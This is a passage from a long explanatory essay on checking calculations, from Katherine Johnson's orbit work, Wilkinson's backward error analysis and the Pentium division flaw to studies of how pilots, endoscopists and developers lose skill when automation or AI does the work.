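To bring a satellite down in a chosen area, controllers have to start its descent over a particular point. Skopinski and Johnson (1960), in *Determination of Azimuth Angle at Burnout*, worked out how to make the satellite pass over that point. The satellite's height, speed and angle of climb when the last rocket stage stops firing determine the size and shape of its orbit. The remaining quantity to choose is the azimuth, the compass direction of flight, measured clockwise from north.

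In their first example, the satellite starts its orbit over Cape Canaveral, at 28.5° N and 279.45° E, and goes round the Earth every 91.585 minutes. After three orbits it has to pass over a point near the coast of southern California, at 34° N and 241° E. The Earth turns underneath it the whole time, so the calculation goes like this:

1. Move the target. The Earth turns about a quarter of a degree a minute, or 68.689° in three orbits. Passing over the target after three orbits is therefore the same as passing, on the first orbit, over a point 68.689° further east, at 309.689° E.
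2. Guess the flight time to that point. It is 30.239° east of the start, and the satellite covers 360° in 91.585 minutes, so the first guess is 7.693 minutes.
3. Add the angle the Earth turns in those minutes, 1.923°, which makes the difference in longitude 32.162°.
4. Use spherical trigonometry to find how far round its orbit the satellite must travel, and from that a better flight time, 6.860 minutes.
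5. Adjust the target for the Earth's bulge at the equator, which slowly twists the orbit. In this example the adjustment was about 1° of longitude and a tenth of a degree of latitude.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the time settles. The next two values are 6.603 and 6.594 minutes.
7. Calculate the azimuth, which comes to 70.541°, or about 20° north of due east.

A person could do all this on a Friden desk calculator, according to NASA's *Katherine G. Johnson*. To check whether the short method was accurate enough, Skopinski and Johnson gave its azimuth to an IBM 704 electronic computer, which calculated the orbit with a fuller model of a rotating, bulging Earth. Their method put the satellite over the target after 281.316 minutes, while the IBM 704 put it 18.6 nautical miles to the west at that moment, about five seconds' flight away. In a second example, with a westward launch, the two results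 differed by 52.2 nautical miles. Skopinski and Johnson called the agreement very good.

Most of the first gap seems to come from an addition error and a rounded figure in the hand calculation. Three orbits take 274.755 minutes, and adding the final 6.594 gives 281.349 minutes, but the hand calculation gives 281.316. The same sum in the second example is correct. The missing two seconds correspond to about 7.5 nautical miles. Skopinski and Johnson also rounded the Earth's rotation from 0.25068 to 0.25 degrees a minute, which over 281 minutes puts the predicted position about 9.5 nautical miles too far east. If the IBM program used the more exact rate, the two together account for about 17 of the 18.6 miles. One of Maskelyne's comparers would have had to trace the difference, but here it was presumably small enough to ignore.

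### John Glenn's request

On 20 February 1962 Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. IBM 7090 computers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland had calculated the trajectory. Johnson remembered that Glenn had asked engineers to "get the girl" to run the same numbers through the same equations on her desk calculator, and had said he was ready to go if she found them good. Her results matched those from the IBM computers.

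Accounts of the check all seem to go back to Johnson's memory. In NASA's *She Was a Computer When Computers Wore Skirts* (2008), she said that "they called over" to have her check the computer's trajectory, but did not say that the request came from Glenn. Margot Lee Shetterly, who interviewed her for *Hidden Figures*, told the space history site collectSPACE that she had gone through boxes of Project Mercury reports and printouts without finding a document that dated the check. Johnson told her it was weeks before the launch, though the date "sort of moved around a little" from one interview to the next. Shetterly's book describes the check as part of Glenn's preparations in the last three days before the launch.

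The later date is a little odd, as collectSPACE's *'Hidden Figures'* (2017) points out. Glenn had already boarded the spacecraft on 27 January and lain there for nearly six hours before cloud forced a postponement. If Johnson had not checked the numbers by then, Glenn was prepared to fly without her check. So either she did the work earlier than the book suggests, or Glenn had second thoughts during the delay.

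Shetterly says Johnson's calculations took a day and a half. Ted Melfi, who directed the film of her book, said three days. Shetterly's figure is probably more reliable, since she had interviewed Johnson at length and Melfi was explaining why his film shortened the work to 25 seconds.

### What Johnson's check could find

Johnson's check was independent only in its arithmetic, because she and the machine used the same equations and data. She could have found a faulty circuit or a mistake in turning the equations into a program. She could also have found a mistyped number if she worked from the original figures rather than a printout of the machine's input. But if an equation was wrong or left out a force that mattered, her answer would have been wrong in the same way.

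NASA made one mistake of each kind at about this time. Clodius (1996), in *ARIANE-5 Failure*, an online discussion, reposted accounts of both. The first comes from Fred Webb, who worked at NASA in the summer of 1963. Webb's office mate was testing an orbit program from the Mercury flights, and its answers were close but not accurate enough. After a couple of weeks he found this line of FORTRAN:

```
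DO 10 I = 1.10
```

The programmer meant to type a comma between the 1 and the 10, which would have made the machine repeat the next few steps ten times. FORTRAN ignored spaces, so with a full stop in place of the comma, the line gave the value 1.10 to a variable called DO10I, and the machine did the steps once. A person working through the equations by hand would have done all ten repetitions and got a different answer, although she would have needed to carry enough digits to see the difference. Webb's office mate noticed the problem because he was running test data with known answers. Webb told the story 27 years later, so the details may not be exact.

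The second mistake helped to destroy Mariner 1, a probe NASA launched towards Venus in July 1962. The historian Paul Ceruzzi traced it to a missing bar over one symbol in the handwritten guidance equations. The bar meant that the computer should use velocities averaged over several readings. Without it, the computer used the raw velocities, which fluctuated. This had done no harm on several earlier launches, but on this one a radar system on the rocket failed and the guidance computer had to rely on the other radar's data. It responded to the fluctuations with corrections the rocket did not need, and the rocket began to behave erratically. A safety officer blew it up about four minutes after launch. A human computer following the same handwritten equations would also have used the raw velocities, unless she knew enough about guidance to notice that the bar was missing.

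Some of Johnson's later work provided a more independent check, because it used different measurements as well as separate arithmetic. Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer* (2017) describes a 1967 report she wrote with two colleagues on guiding a spacecraft by hand if its automatic guidance failed between the Earth and the Moon. The crew would find their position by sighting on stars, then use tables prepared in advance to work out where they were heading.

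### Rounding errors

Even if the equations, the data and every step of the arithmetic are right, the answer can still be badly wrong, because people and machines keep only a limited number of digits. For example, suppose a calculation starts with 1/e, which is 0.367879 to six decimal places, multiplies it by 2 and subtracts the result from 1. It then repeats these two steps on each new number, multiplying by 3, then by 4, and so on up to 9. With exact arithmetic, the numbers stay positive and slowly get smaller.

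| Multiplier | Six decimal places | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.264242 | 0.264241 |
| 5 | 0.145480 | 0.145533 |
| 7 | 0.110160 | 0.112384 |
| 8 | 0.118720 | 0.100932 |
| 9 | −0.068480 | 0.091612 |

The only error is in the first number, which is off by less than half a unit in its last digit, but the successive multiplications make that error 362,880 times as large. A second person who started from 0.367879 would get the same wrong answer, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the error. A checker has to know how errors grow in this procedure, or at least be suspicious of a negative number.

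Table-makers often calculate each value from the previous ones. According to NIST's history of the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, this can lead to "ruinous errors" and has spoiled many calculations that looked straightforward. Frank Olver, who wrote one of the book's chapters, later found a reliable procedure for an important class of such calculations.

### Wilkinson's equations

The British mathematician James Wilkinson did more than anyone else to turn the study of rounding errors into a general method. In his Turing Award lecture, *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst* (Wilkinson, 1970), he traced his interest to a puzzle he encountered as a wartime ballistics researcher.

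Wilkinson's supervisor had given him twelve equations in twelve unknowns. Wilkinson solved them on a desk calculator by elimination, which means subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until only one unknown is left. He worked to ten decimal places. By the time he reached the last unknown, its coefficient had shrunk to about 0.00004. Four of his ten digits had become zeros, so he thought he could trust the answer to six figures at most. He wrote down all ten anyway, because people using desk machines made fewer blunders if they stuck to a fixed pattern.

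Then he put his answers back into the original equations, as any well-trained human computer would have done. All twelve agreed to ten figures. He could not see how answers accurate to six figures could fit so well, but it was wartime and he was already late. He told his supervisor that he had "the exact solution" to a problem that differed from the given one only in the tenth figure.

In 1946 Wilkinson joined the National Physical Laboratory, near London, where he worked with Turing on the design of an electronic computer. Many mathematicians then believed elimination was hopeless for large problems. Some had calculated that the error could grow in proportion to 4ⁿ for n equations. For 18 equations, that is a factor of nearly 70 billion, enough to wipe out all ten digits.

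Some time after Wilkinson arrived, the laboratory received a real set of 18 equations. After discussing the theory, he, Turing, Leslie Fox and Charles Goodwin decided to solve it on desk calculators. Turing expected to fail. The result was the same as before. The last coefficient was about 0.0001, and the answers fitted the original equations to ten places. Refining the solution showed that the first one had been right to almost six figures. About a year later Turing wrote a paper on rounding errors. That paper and one by John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine did much to end the pessimism.

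### Backward error

Wilkinson's remark to his supervisor contains the main idea of backward error analysis. The forward error is the distance between the computed answer and the true answer. *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) defines the backward error as the smallest change in the data that would make the computed answer exactly right.

Take these two equations, whose solution is x = 1 and y = 1:

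x + y = 2

x + 1.001y = 2.001

Suppose somebody gets x = 2 and y = 0. Both numbers are wrong by 1, so the forward error is 100 per cent. Putting them back into the equations gives 2 and 2, so the first equation fits exactly and the second is off by 0.001. The wrong answer is the exact solution to a problem in which 2.001 has become 2.000, so the backward error is at most 0.05 per cent.

The equations describe two nearly parallel lines, and a slight shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way. The condition number measures this sensitivity, and a rule of thumb links it to the two kinds of error:

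forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

This explains what had puzzled Wilkinson. His answers fitted the equations to about one part in 10¹⁰. If the equations magnified errors about 10,000 times, as the small last coefficient suggests, the answers would be accurate to about one part in a million, or six figures.

A checker can use this distinction to find the source of an error. A large backward error means something is wrong with the arithmetic or the method. If the backward error is small but the condition number is large, the method has worked and more careful arithmetic may be pointless. In the example, if 2.001 came from an instrument that reads to the nearest 0.001, nobody could tell from the data whether x is 1 or 2.

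Substituting the answers back into the equations also takes much less arithmetic than solving them again. For twelve equations, elimination takes about 700 multiplications and divisions, while substitution takes 144. For a hundred equations, elimination takes about 343,000 and substitution takes 10,000.

Hammarling and Higham point out that Wilkinson first analysed errors in this way for short programs dealing with polynomials on the laboratory's Pilot ACE computer. He later wrote that applying the analysis to elimination "did not occur to me for one moment". The step from the desk calculator to a theory was therefore less direct than his lecture may suggest.

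Wilkinson saw its wider use only while calculating eigenvalues on the same machine. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. He found them one at a time and removed each from the matrix before looking for the next. Most people thought this would let errors build up, so he tested each result by applying the original matrix to the vector. The mismatch stayed tiny. He realised that his results were exactly right for a matrix that differed from the original by about the same tiny amount. He credited von Neumann and Goldstine with the first analysis of this kind, in 1947.

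So the habit of substituting answers back, which Wilkinson had learned on a desk calculator, contributed to a theory about electronic machines. The theory also let a mathematician check a method for every problem people would use it on, by proving that its backward error was always small, whereas a comparer's work had covered only one table. Very few people could produce such a proof, and Wilkinson complained in 1970 that most users of these methods were slow to learn the results.

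### The Handbook as a source of test values

Most users needed something simpler, and for many that was a printed table. In September 1954, 28 people who made or used tables met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss whether electronic computers had made tables unnecessary. They decided that tables were still needed, and asked for a handbook for the "occasional computer", meaning a person.

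Abramowitz and Stegun's *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* came from the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. Staff had produced most of the tables by hand on desk calculators. The introduction explains that some tables give values to many digits at irregular intervals, so they are useless for looking up the values in between. These were "key values" for testing computer programs. The Tables Project had used its own key values in much the same way, to test a chain of hand multiplications.

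A programmer could run a new program on one of these inputs and compare the result with the book. Whether this revealed a mistake depended on the input. Suppose a program for e^x mistakenly stops after the first four terms of the series, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6. At x = 0.1 it gives 1.10517, which is correct to five decimal places. At x = 5 it gives 39.33 instead of 148.41. A programmer who tested only small inputs would have missed the mistake. *test_values*, a present-day collection of such numbers that lists the Handbook as a source, warns that its data may not cover a wide enough range.

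The book had errors too. The 1972 printing lists about 130 pages of the original, out of just over a thousand, that needed correction. If a program and the book disagreed, a careful user could not assume that the program was wrong.

Lozier (1997), in *Toward a Revised NBS Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, wrote that the printed tables no longer had the precision or range to test current software. Programs could easily produce much larger tables, but nobody could be sure they were reliable. Lozier wanted a standard library of programs, with strict limits on every error, to replace the printed tables as the reference for testing software. People would then have to trust the library instead of the tables, and someone would have to check it by mathematical analysis.

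### The Pentium division fault

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, used nearly all these kinds of checks in 1994. He was studying twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. His program found them and summed their reciprocals (1/11, 1/13 and so on). He divided the work among several personal computers, and in March he added one with Intel's new Pentium processor.

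*Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes the checks Nicely had built into his program. The program counted primes so that he could compare the totals with published ones. It also calculated every reciprocal twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit, which handles numbers with decimal points, and once with software that used whole numbers and kept many more digits.

On 13 June his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. He spent the summer searching about 3,000 lines of his code. He found a fault in the compiler, the program that translated his code for the machine, and for a while thought it explained the discrepancy. But on 4 October he noticed that the sum of the reciprocals on the Pentium differed from the sum on an older machine with Intel's 486 processor. The difference was far too large to be rounding error.

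His two methods of calculating reciprocals had not revealed this. Their sums on the Pentium differed, but by less than he expected from rounding. The whole-number software still used the floating-point unit for a few operations, so its results were slightly wrong too. He discovered the shared error only because he also had a different processor.

Nicely narrowed the search to a single pair of primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. Then he ruled out the other possible causes:

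| Possible cause | What he tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler | The same division in another language and in a spreadsheet | Still wrong |
| The circuit board | A Pentium on another manufacturer's board | Still wrong |
| The bus connecting the processor to other parts | A 486 machine with the same type of bus | Correct |
| The floating-point unit | The Pentium with that unit switched off | Correct |

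An earlier test had misled him for a time. He tried to switch off the floating-point unit and still got the wrong answer, apparently because the unit was still on. On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, and it gave the same wrong answer. The same error on three Pentiums was evidence that the design was faulty.

After he publicised the problem, an engineer named Tim Coe found a division that shows it more clearly:

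| | 4195835 ÷ 3145727 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449 |
| Pentium | 1.333739069 |

Multiplying back catches this error, but a rough estimate would not, because both answers are about 1.33. Multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835, but with the Pentium's quotient the result is 256 too small. Multiplying back is the same kind of check as Wilkinson's substitution, and the person doing it does not need to know how the processor divides.

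The Pentium divided by a method like long division, using a built-in table to choose each part of the answer. Five cells in the table were blank by mistake. Most divisions never reached those cells, and Intel estimated that about one in 9 billion random divisions would go wrong. IBM said that errors would be thousands or millions of times more common in ordinary spreadsheets, because the numbers in them are not random. Nicely thought Intel's figure was more realistic than IBM's, though a bit optimistic.

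Intel had already found the fault that May or June while testing a similar unit for a later processor, but had not told its customers. Intel called the fault "an extremely minor technical problem", according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). After weeks of bad publicity, it offered to replace every faulty chip, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million.

### Who could still check

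Older methods of checking were still useful in Nicely's discovery. He compared his results with known values and repeated the work on a different machine. Without an estimate of how much error rounding should produce, he would have had no reason to think the difference between the two processors was too large. Routine hand calculation played no part, and by 1997 Lozier was describing interpolation in printed tables, once a basic skill for a human computer, as obsolete.

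Probably far fewer people had these skills than in the days of the big computing offices, although nobody seems to have counted them. Wilkinson thought that even specialists were losing influence. In the early days the same people had often designed computers and studied numerical methods, and he had spent two or three years as an electronic engineer building the Pilot ACE. By 1970, he said, most numerical analysts had stopped taking responsibility for how machines did arithmetic.

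The Pentium fault is weaker evidence that people had lost the skill of checking than it may seem. Thomas Nicely noted that roughly a million people had used the chip for over a year without noticing the fault, and suggested that either it didn't matter to them or they were very careless. But the errors were so rare that most users probably never had one to notice. His workplace later kept two faulty machines in public use and offered a reward to anyone who encountered an error in ordinary work, but nobody claimed it in five years.

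Nicely advised anyone whose calculation could affect a person's life to do it in two entirely different ways. He later found more than fifty other machine errors, mostly from faulty memory and disks. In several cases, he had no reason to doubt the result until a second machine gave a different one.

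## Experiments on people who supervise machines, 1983 to 2026

Thomas Nicely could question his Pentium's answers because he had written the program himself and knew how much rounding error to expect. Automation tends to deprive people of this kind of knowledge, according to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls a continuous process and an operator watches in case something goes wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

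1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and, if it fails, find the fault and take over.
2. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who was once experienced but has spent a long time only watching may now perform like a beginner.
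3. Finding a fault requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall this easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises mostly doesn't stick.
4. The operator also has to know what state the process is in. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly gets no such chance.
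5. By the time the operator steps in, something has probably gone wrong, and correcting it takes unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill than normal, just when lack of practice has left them with less.

Experiments had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour, much as French psychologists had concluded about calculating-machine operators in 1931. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to supervise a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator has no good way of knowing which decisions to reject.

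Her paper covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once worked manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. American telephone companies were in a similar position between the wars, when they gave the harder calls to women who had learned the job before dial switching.

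Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure skill loss herself. Some of her argument also depends on time pressure. She thought people who were not in a hurry could be "impressive problem solvers". A person reviewing an experiment usually has more time than a person stabilising a reactor, but her points about practice and knowledge apply even without time pressure.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to people who supervise AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their position paper presents no new data, so its case depends on experiments by others.

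### Airline pilots

Modern airliners mostly fly themselves, but their pilots must be able to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots could do this. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator, in sessions totaling about five hours. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a route.

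To test how well pilots flew by hand, the researchers turned off the automation in stages. At the middle stage, the pilot worked the controls but followed a flight director, a display that shows how to steer, while an autothrottle managed the engines. At the last stage the pilot had neither, and only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying that way. The table shows how many of their assigned courses, speeds and altitudes the 16 pilots missed while approaching the airport area.

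| Missed assignments, out of 48 | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director and autothrottle | By hand, with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When the pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with partial automation and only 2 of 32 with none. So their hand-flying had held up fairly well without practice, and the worst results came when they shared control with the automation. Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot was off.

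The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, which they had all learned in training but no longer practised. All but one could tune in a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misplaced the point where they had to abandon the landing by two miles or more. Three went below the minimum safe altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

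The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults.

| Pilots, out of 16, who | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | Wrong airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
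| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate well enough to avoid problems. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the eleven who did check. When the airspeed reading was false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning between four and thirteen times.

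The study cannot show how much the pilots' skills had declined, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand. The evidence of a decline is that the pilots had once passed training in these skills. The simulated copilot also withheld help that a real one would give, so the errors probably overstate the danger on an actual flight.

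About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. Pilots spent 20 per cent of the time on autopilot thinking about things unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 per cent when they flew without any aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think these pilots had lost the habit of following the flight because they stopped doing so when the computer was navigating. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who were always weaker navigators may also be more prone to mind-wandering.

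### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. In pooled results from 20 randomised trials, this help led doctors to find adenomas in about 8 more patients per 100. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to the AI performed without it.

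Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had at least eight years of experience and had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but they were too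 rare for the study to detect a moderate fall.

This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, other changes in the mix of patients and the season (the study compared autumn with winter) as possible explanations.

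A heavier workload may be the most serious alternative explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. The later figure excludes the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Doctors could have missed more growths because they were rushed rather than because of the AI.

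Calling the result deskilling is also questionable. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of the colonoscopies in the study without it. With a busier schedule, they may have done about as many unaided examinations as before. If the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is probably not the main reason. More likely, the doctors had got used to the AI pointing things out and searched the screen less carefully on days when it was off.

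A newer study found no loss in doctors' performance after AI was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

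| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was in use. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent almost disappears once the researchers account for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found polyps least often before the AI was introduced did few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

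A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out some harm. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31. A fall to 23 would be nearly as large as the one in Poland, though the best estimate of the change in Norway is much smaller. The Norwegian study also covered more than three years, so the season is less likely to have affected it. But it had no group that never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a loss.

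A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But it used past records of only six doctors, so those who trained with AI may simply have been better doctors to begin with.

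### Developers learning a new library

The pilots and most of the doctors already had the skill being studied. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire a new skill when AI does part of the work. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

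The researchers randomly assigned half the developers to work with an AI assistant, which could write complete solutions, and half to work without one. Everyone could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap is probably slightly smaller, because the paper reports it as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 per cent. It was widest on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code.

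The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
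|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. The twelve in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as developers who had no AI. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. People who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

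The developers without AI may have learned much of what they did from their mistakes. The typical developer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of those errors required understanding how Trio works to fix. The women who worked on ENIAC had similarly learned about their machine by tracing its faults.

The experiment has clear limits. It lasted about an hour, so nobody knows whether the gap would grow or close over months of work. Participants were told to finish as fast as possible, and none needed Trio for their job. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, which is much less capable than current coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they require less work from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

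The researchers also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In two trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the no-AI group used it anyway, so the researchers had to switch to a different recruitment platform and record screens.

Newer studies outside programming jobs suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. As with the developers' habits, people may have asked for help partly because they found the puzzles difficult.

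*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on team lists for two elite contests. Among recent users who reached one of these contests, a shift towards AI use was even associated with better results when AI was unavailable. The researchers' explanation is that qualifying for the contests selects people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. The data fit this explanation, but the study is observational and the signs of AI use are indirect.

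The design of the tool also matters. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. The tutor's designers made sure students did the reasoning steps themselves.

None of this measures what AI is doing to skills across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is hard to measure. Controlled experiments can test what people have learned, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data cover millions of people but record only what they produce with AI, not what they could do without it.

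AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling at their own conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and this one would not cover the journals where the pilot and colonoscopy studies appeared.

### Ability and effort

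A person can fail to catch an error because they no longer know how, or because they have stopped looking. Daniel Selsam mentioned both causes in his remark about OpenAI's researchers, and most of these experiments cannot fully separate them. The pilots' wandering thoughts and the Polish doctors' results could have either cause. Some developers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group wrote afterwards that they had felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. Because they put in too little effort during the task, they didn't know enough when they took the quiz.

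Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Mosier and colleagues (1996) that people who see themselves as accountable for their decisions check more and show less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. However, a manager who tells people they are responsible may not make them feel accountable. More checking also helps only if the person can recognise an error. Most of the pilots who looked at a second altimeter still flew at the wrong altitude.

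### How fast skills fade, and whether practice restores them

The clearest evidence on how quickly unused skills fade is from 1971. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could scan the instruments and handle the controls almost as well as before, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

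Casner's pilots showed the same split after years of automated flying, which makes it more convincing. It is also consistent with American rules, which let a pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but on instruments after no more than six months.

Judging research is more like the skills that faded, since an evaluator has to keep track of a long procedure and notice when a result looks wrong. But this is only an analogy, and the colonoscopy studies are a reason to be cautious about it, because they disagree about whether experienced doctors lost any skill after months of using AI.

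The evidence that practice restores a lost skill is weaker than the evidence that skills fade. None of these studies took people whose skill had declined, gave them practice and tested them again. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned about this in 1983. Nobody can simulate a fault nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies.

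The Norwegian study offers a hint that practice without AI might restore skill. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed, and the researchers averaged the results over that whole phase, so a decline in the first few weeks followed by a recovery might not show. The Polish doctors never had a long period without AI, which could explain why their detection rate fell and the Norwegians' did not, but chance and the heavier workload in Poland could explain the difference equally well.

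Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during every shift. The Polish doctors had much more unaided practice than that, since they worked without AI on about half their cases. If AI did reduce their detection rate, regular practice was not enough to prevent the decline.

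## AI takes over research work, 2025 to December 2026

Researchers at the leading AI companies get much less practice working without AI than the Polish doctors did. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work and at least "collaborates" on more than 90 per cent.

These terms come from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. As Bodkin and colleagues quote it, AI leads when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. They point out that the person doesn't need to understand the work to do this.

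AI's share of the code is larger still. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has also put his company's share at 80 per cent. Sundar Pichai said that AI writes 75 per cent of new code at Google and that engineers approve it.

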